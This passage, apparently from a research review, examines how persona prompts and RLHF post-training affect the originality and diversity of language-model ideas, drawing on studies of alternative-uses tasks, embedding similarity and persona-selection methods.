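The judge may also rate answers as more original just because they are more detailed. This would raise the scores of conscientious personas, which tended to give more detail on every task. This bias could explain some of their advantage on the instances and scientific tasks, but not their lower originality on alternative uses, where it would also have raised their scores.

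The highest average originality score on the similarities task, 4.92, deserves particular caution. The second-highest was 4.23, and the other 30 personas scored not far below that. The top persona also gave fewer and less detailed answers than most. It may have been unusually inventive, or the judge may have mistaken odd, unhelpful replies for original ones. Removing that persona would shrink the gap between the highest and lowest averages from 1.44 points to 0.75.

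Duan and colleagues also ran GLM-4-Flash at a low sampling temperature (0.2), and personas might have a larger effect at higher temperatures. The averages cover only the 32 personas, so they do not show whether any of them was more or less original than the model's default character. Even a reliable difference between agreeable and disagreeable personas would not show which of the two differed from the model's usual level of originality.

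GLM-4-Flash and GPT-4o Mini are much less capable than the models of 2026, and it is hard to say in which direction newer models' results would differ. Fitz and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at acting out a trait because they understand more fully what it implies. Such a model, playing a dutiful clerk, might exaggerate the clerk's dullness, or it might recognise that a dutiful clerk told to find unusual uses for a brick would work hard at it. Sakai and colleagues' results with GPT-5 give some support to the second possibility. Hedrih reports that older models became easier to exploit as they became more cooperative, whereas newer ones cooperated with partners who cooperated in return and were cautious with those who did not. GPT-5 is the newest model in these experiments, but Sakai and colleagues tested its cooperation rather than its originality.

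### Roles instead of traits

People's originality can change with the character they imagine being. In a 2016 experiment by Dumas and Dunbar, students who imagined being eccentric poets scored higher on divergent thinking than students who imagined being rigid librarians. The experiment resembles a persona prompt more closely than a personality questionnaire does, because the students took on a role for the length of a test. However, the words "eccentric" and "rigid" hint at how original to be. The result shows that such hints work, but not that becoming more dutiful would make a student's ideas less original.

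In *Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues assigned models the roles of engineer, farmer, merchant, scientist, artist and primary school pupil. The models answered questions from seven creative tasks, including unusual uses, and GPT-4 scored the answers. The scientist role scored highest on every measure, ahead of the artist. Zhao and colleagues relate this to the scientist's knowledge and education. But each model had the same knowledge in every role, so the role must have affected how the model used that knowledge or how GPT-4 judged the answers.

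With the other five roles, the model produced fewer ideas in fewer categories than it did with no role, but the ideas were more original. This was true of the farmer and the merchant, roles not usually associated with unusual ideas, as well as the artist. Simply having a role may therefore raise originality, perhaps because a model playing a merchant lists uses for a brick that it would not list as a general assistant. Shorter lists may also leave out some of the ordinary answers, as Carla's list of one does.

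This complicates any test of an agreeable persona. Suppose a researcher compares the prompt "You are an agreeable nurse" with no persona and finds that the nurse prompt produces more original answers. The nurse role may have caused the improvement, and the agreeableness may have reduced it. To separate the two effects, the researcher would need to compare "You are an agreeable nurse" with "You are a nurse."

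#### A correlation between models

Zhao and colleagues also gave the models personality questionnaires and correlated the trait scores with overall creativity. More agreeable models were less creative (-0.50), while more conscientious models were more creative (0.49). Openness, the trait most consistently linked to creativity in people, was almost unrelated to creativity in the models (0.05). The agreeableness correlation appears to be the strongest evidence for the trade-off in any of these experiments. It is five times as large as the illustrative human correlation of -0.10.

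The figure probably rests on very few independent observations. Zhao and colleagues tested six models: GPT-3.5, two versions of Llama 2, two of Vicuna and one of Qwen. Emotional intelligence and empathy had the same correlation with creativity to four decimal places. Two different questionnaires would rarely match this closely across hundreds of separate subjects, but they easily could if both ranked the same six models in the same order. The reported significance levels are too strong for a sample of six, so the analysis must have counted many results from each model as if they were independent, which is the mistake Lin warns about.

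With only six models, one or two can determine the correlation. GPT-3.5 was the most creative and Qwen the least, and they differ in size, training data and many other respects. If Qwen happened to rate itself as agreeable and GPT-3.5 did not, that alone could produce a large negative correlation. Even a sound correlation between models would not show whether a model becomes less creative when a developer makes it more agreeable.

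The creativity measure combines originality with the number, variety and detail of the ideas, so a model can score well by writing long, thorough lists. That may be why conscientiousness scored so well. On the unusual uses task, GPT-3.5 scored 5 out of 5 for the number of ideas and 4.67 for originality, which leaves little room to detect an improvement.

#### Asking for originality directly

Zhao and colleagues also tested prompts that explained what makes an answer creative, without assigning any role. These prompts raised originality and the variety of ideas across the seven tasks combined. Asking a model to revise its first answer using the same explanation also raised originality but reduced the number of ideas. The explanation did not improve overall creativity on the unusual uses task, perhaps because that task already calls for uncommon answers.

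A developer who needs a compliant assistant could test this by keeping the instruction to be compliant, adding a sentence that says uncommon ideas are welcome, and scoring the originality of the assistant's uses for a brick with and without that sentence. If the assistant is compliant, the added sentence may make its answers more original, much as the competitions at the Chinese manufacturing firms gave conscientious workers a reason to look for new methods.

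## Whether changing the persona widens a model's range of ideas

A model's answers can each be original and still be alike, as when a chatbot tells every user who asks for unusual uses for a brick to grind it into pigment. Idea diversity, meaning how much a set of answers differ, therefore has to be measured separately from originality. Trait prompts had only small and inconsistent effects on the originality of single answers. But a model could produce a narrow range of ideas under every persona, agreeable or not, because of how its developers trained it.

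### How training for approval can narrow output

Much post-training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot's weights to make it write answers that the reward model rates highly. If raters slightly prefer familiar answers to strange ones, training passes this preference on to the chatbot. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, call this a typicality bias. Citing Zhang and colleagues' *Verbalized Sampling*, they add that developers combine many raters' judgements into one signal, so the model learns what suits raters on average.

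In the standard version of RLHF, a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original one. The best balance between reward and penalty gives each answer a new probability proportional to:

old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is small, even a slight preference among raters has a large effect. The table applies the formula to invented answers about the brick. The weight in the table is e^(reward / β).

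| Answer | Before training | Weight | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a wall | 30% | 8 | 65% |
| Use it as a doorstop | 20% | 4 | 22% |
| Use it as a bookend | 15% | 2 | 8% |
| Grind it into pigment | 15% | 1 | 4% |
| An off-topic reply | 20% | 0.1 | 1% |

Training improved the typical reply, because the model now almost never goes off topic, but it also narrowed the range of replies. The chance that the model would tell two users both to build a wall rose from 9% to 43%. The assistant's character did not contribute to this, since the raters judged only the answers.

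A model's output could narrow even if raters did not prefer familiar ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open questions. Raters often disagreed, and quite different answers could have similar average ratings. Reward models matched the human ratings less well among such answers. A reward model might therefore score the doorstop above the bookend even if people like them equally, and training would then favour the doorstop. Part of the poorer match is statistical, because any scorer's correlation with human ratings tends to fall when the answers hardly differ in quality.

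### Evidence that models repeat themselves

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that RLHF narrows output. It compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and with best-of-N sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted rating. RLHF models performed better than supervised models on inputs unlike their training examples, but their outputs were less varied, as in the brick example.

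*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), describes the output of RLHF models as low in entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured diversity after each stage of post-training and found that supervised and reward-based training had different effects on the variety of a model's word-by-word predictions and of its whole answers.

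Jiang and colleagues studied repetition on a much larger scale, testing more than 70 models on 100 open-ended questions drawn from real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each question 50 times. They scored the similarity of answers by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, with 1 as the maximum score. For the 25 models reported in detail, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. For example, two Qwen models produced the same nine words when asked for a motto for a self-help page.

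Jiang and colleagues leave open what caused the repetition and list pre-training, post-training and memorisation among the possible causes. These figures do not show that post-training was responsible.

The figures also make the repetition look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same question had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. They compared this with the similarity between answers to different questions, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter comparison, between answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief who steals hours. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic, a length and a chatbot's style,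 and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs above 0.8 are more than a thousand times as common among answers to the same question as among unrelated answers. There is real repetition, but such pairs are only two to three times as common as they are among answers that express different ideas.

Embeddings can also exaggerate the difference between models and people. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people suggested eating more fruit in different words, and their answers had a similarity of only 0.37. A model proposed two different products, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which scored 0.71 because the model described them in similar terms.

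Even a count of ideas is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found that 80.5% compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many would make it if asked today, so the figure alone doesn't show that the models severely lack imagination. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned the data because they suspected that most of the answers came from chatbots.

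### A different persona for each session

Deng and colleagues did compare GPT-4o with people. They asked 121 people to propose ten fitness products each, one at a time, and excluded 22 who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens and might have looked for help. GPT-4o then did the same task in 99 separate sessions. A language model sorted every idea by the fitness goal it served, the psychological need it met and the form it took. For example, a portable dumbbell set for holidays counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The three dimensions have 28 categories in all, which allow 810 combinations.

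The people's ideas covered 208 combinations and GPT-4o's covered 89. Yet a single GPT-4o session ranged about as widely as a single person did, with each further idea adding an average of 1.02 new categories out of a possible 3 in both groups. The GPT-4o sessions covered fewer combinations in total because their ideas overlapped so much, as if one person had done the task 99 times without remembering the earlier attempts. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5 only increased the number of combinations from 89 to 97, and at 2 the output was often garbled.

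The researchers then gave each session its own persona. They drew "ordinary" personas at random from a public collection of over 200,000 descriptions. These included a father who appreciates ballet and an award-winning ink chemist. "Creative" personas were fitness entrepreneurs, such as a co-founder of Peloton. Deng and colleagues later repeated the experiment with two newer models. In the table, the first-idea column shows how many categories the first ideas from ten sessions covered on average. The last column shows how many new categories each further idea added within a session.

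| Ideas from | Combinations, all sessions | Categories, ten first ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 89 | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 208 | 14.05 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, creative personas | 164 | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no persona | 63 | 9.14 | 0.895 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary personas | 215 | 14.11 | 0.680 |
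| Gemini 3.1 Pro, creative personas | 196 | 14.11 | 0.641 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no persona | 68 | 4.22 | 0.992 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary personas | 198 | 13.05 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, creative personas | 172 | 12.99 | 0.815 |

Personas made the sessions much more varied as a group in all three models, most of all in GPT-5.6 Sol. Without personas, its ten opening ideas covered only 4.22 categories, compared with 3 for ten ideas of exactly the same kind, so nearly every session began with the same kind of product. With personas, its opening ideas were almost as varied as people's.

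Within a session, however, personas usually made the model repeat itself more. Ordinary personas lowered GPT-4o's rate from 1.023 to 0.875 new categories per idea, or about one category fewer over the nine ideas after the first. Creative personas did not differ reliably from the default in GPT-4o, but in both newer models they increased repetition about as much as ordinary ones did. Deng and colleagues attribute the repetition to the persona staying in the input while the model writes, so that every later idea has to suit the same character.

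Ordinary personas covered more combinations than creative ones in every model. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to represent famous entrepreneurs similarly because writers so often mention them together. The advantage is uncertain in GPT-5.6 Sol, where a test that shuffled sessions between the two groups gave a p-value of 0.07, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

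These gains came from using 99 different personas, whereas a developer usually writes one system prompt for all users. If every session used the ballet-loving father persona, the sessions would presumably all start from his part of the subject, and each might still repeat itself more than usual. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a case closer to the developer's by giving 15 models the same persona, a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. The embeddings of the models' metaphors became much more spread out, and the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the effective number of ideas, which is the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and the change was not statistically significant. The prompt also explicitly asked for imagery without clichés, so the poet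 persona may have contributed little to any improvement.

#### Telling the model to revise

Deng and colleagues reduced the repetition within sessions by having the model draft ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then write out the ideas. With this procedure and ordinary personas, GPT-4o covered 264 combinations and GPT-5.6 Sol covered 263, both well above the 208 covered by humans. The number of new categories per additional idea rose to 1.067 in GPT-4o and 1.215 in GPT-5.6 Sol.

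A separate group of 83 people also wrote ten short summaries and then revised them to be as different as possible from their first versions. Their ideas were no more varied than those of people who had only listed ten products. The comparison between people and models is slightly uneven because their instructions were worded differently. It also covers only fitness products, and the researchers did not measure whether the additional ideas were original or useful.

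### Choosing personas that are far apart

Personas drawn at random may overlap, as two nurses from the same town would. Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, looked for small sets of personas that overlap less. They turned persona descriptions into embeddings, so that the distance between two descriptions measures how different they are, and compared four methods:

- Coverage selects existing personas that together lie close to as much of the pool as possible.
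- Dispersion selects existing personas so that even the two most similar ones are as far apart as possible.
- Uniform sampling divides the space of possible personas into regions and has a language model write new personas for all the regions it can reach, before coverage makes the final selection.
- Evolution takes the most isolated personas, has a language model rewrite them and keeps versions that land in sparsely populated regions, before dispersion makes the final selection.

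Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, then suggested 25 alternative uses for each of several objects, such as a tin can. The researchers measured how widely the answers were spread and how many kinds of use they included, and scored originality by how far the answers were from a list of common uses. They also had the answers rated for usefulness. The table gives the results for the most relevant prompts. Some figures are approximate because they are calculated from published percentages.

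| Prompt | Spread | Kinds of use in 25 answers | Originality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1.42 | about 7 | 10.79 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | about 8 | 11.89 | 4.28 |
| Evolved personas | 2.53 | about 11 | 13.61 | 4.08 |
| Creative prompt, no personas | about 5.2 | about 12 | 17.15 | about 3.4 |
| Creative prompt and evolved personas | 6.11 | about 14 | 17.65 | 3.38 |

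Evolved personas increased the spread by 78.8% compared with the task alone. A prompt that encouraged creativity, with no persona, increased the spread considerably more and also raised originality more. Adding evolved personas to that prompt increased the spread by another 18.6% but originality by only 2.9%. A creative prompt is therefore a better starting point than a persona for getting unusual ideas.

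The creative prompt lowered usefulness by almost a full point, compared with 0.22 for the evolved personas. A firm that needs ideas it can act on might reasonably prefer the personas.

The distance between personas is an imperfect guide to how varied their answers will be. Across 14 sets of personas, the two correlated at 0.40 on the alternative-uses task, but the 90% confidence interval ran from -0.19 to 0.78. In a more direct comparison of six pairs of sets that differed only in how the personas were selected, however, the dispersed personas always produced more varied answers than the ones chosen for coverage.

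Deng's and Moon's teams varied mainly the personas' occupations, interests and circumstances, and did not set levels of agreeableness or conscientiousness. The ink chemist and the ballet-loving father could be equally agreeable and still suggest different products, because one thinks of ink and the other of dance. The gains are therefore not evidence that a developer has to make an assistant less agreeable to get more varied ideas.

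### How much of the narrowing a prompt can reverse

The brick example can show why a persona might restore a rare idea without undoing the training. Suppose that, before training, a prompt to answer as the ink chemist would have produced the pigment idea 60% of the time and each of the other four answers 10% of the time. If training applies the same weights as before, the pigment's share falls to 30%, which is half its share before training but still far above the 4% that the model gives with no persona. The narrowing occurs under both prompts, but the persona offsets it by giving the pigment idea a higher starting share.

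In the fitness experiment, the amount of narrowing that personas reversed depends on the measure. On combinations of categories, ordinary personas closed the whole gap with people in GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93% of it in GPT-5.6 Sol. Deng and colleagues also report an embedding measure on which people score 11.6:

| Model | No persona | Ordinary personas | Personas and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
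| GPT-4o | 6.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.6 | 9.9 | 10.1 |

By this measure, personas alone closed 34% to 71% of the gap, and personas with revision closed 63% to 91%. Style probably explains some of the remaining gap, since embeddings depend partly on wording and a chatbot tends to phrase different ideas in the same way.

Post-training seems to have made many ideas unlikely by default without erasing them, because a prompt could not bring back ideas that were gone from the weights. In that respect the narrowness belongs to the model's default character, and it returns as soon as the persona prompt is removed. It doesn't look much like a fixed trait, because a fixed trait should appear across the roles a model plays, and most of the narrowness disappears when the roles differ.

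It is less certain whether the training method is to blame. Deng and colleagues think that the first stage of training also contributes, because it merges the writing of millions of people into one distribution. But merging alone should not make separate sessions alike. If 10% of writers would suggest grinding the brick into pigment, a model that had learned the merged distribution perfectly would suggest it in 10% of sessions, as often as people chosen at random from those writers. Something has to raise the common answers above their share in the text, which RLHF can do. The first stage could still contribute if the text is less varied than people's ideas, since people may seldom write down odd uses for a brick.

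Deng and colleagues also suggest that the problem is growing, because GPT-5.6 Sol's opening ideas were much less varied than GPT-4o's. They think one plausible cause is that recent post-training puts more emphasis on reliability and instruction-following. But Gemini 3.1 Pro is also newer than GPT-4o, and its opening ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's, so the decline may be due to one company's choices rather than a limit that all developers face. None of the persona experiments compared a model with its own version from before post-training, so the evidence against RLHF still comes mainly from older work, such as Kirk and colleagues' study.

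The comparison with people is misleading here because 99 sessions of one assistant all start from nearly the same place, whether or not the assistant is agreeable. If the manager hires 99 very agreeable applicants, she still gets 99 different sets of experiences, so their ideas will differ even if each person is slightly less original than average. For a company that wants many different ideas, the sessions' shared starting point is likely to matter more than the small effects of trait prompts.

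Compliance may help a model produce a wider range of ideas. Models gained variety when they revised their lists, but people did not. Deng and colleagues think this is because post-training makes models follow instructions persistently, including instructions to abandon their first ideas. If they are right, a less compliant model would be harder to steer away from its first ideas.
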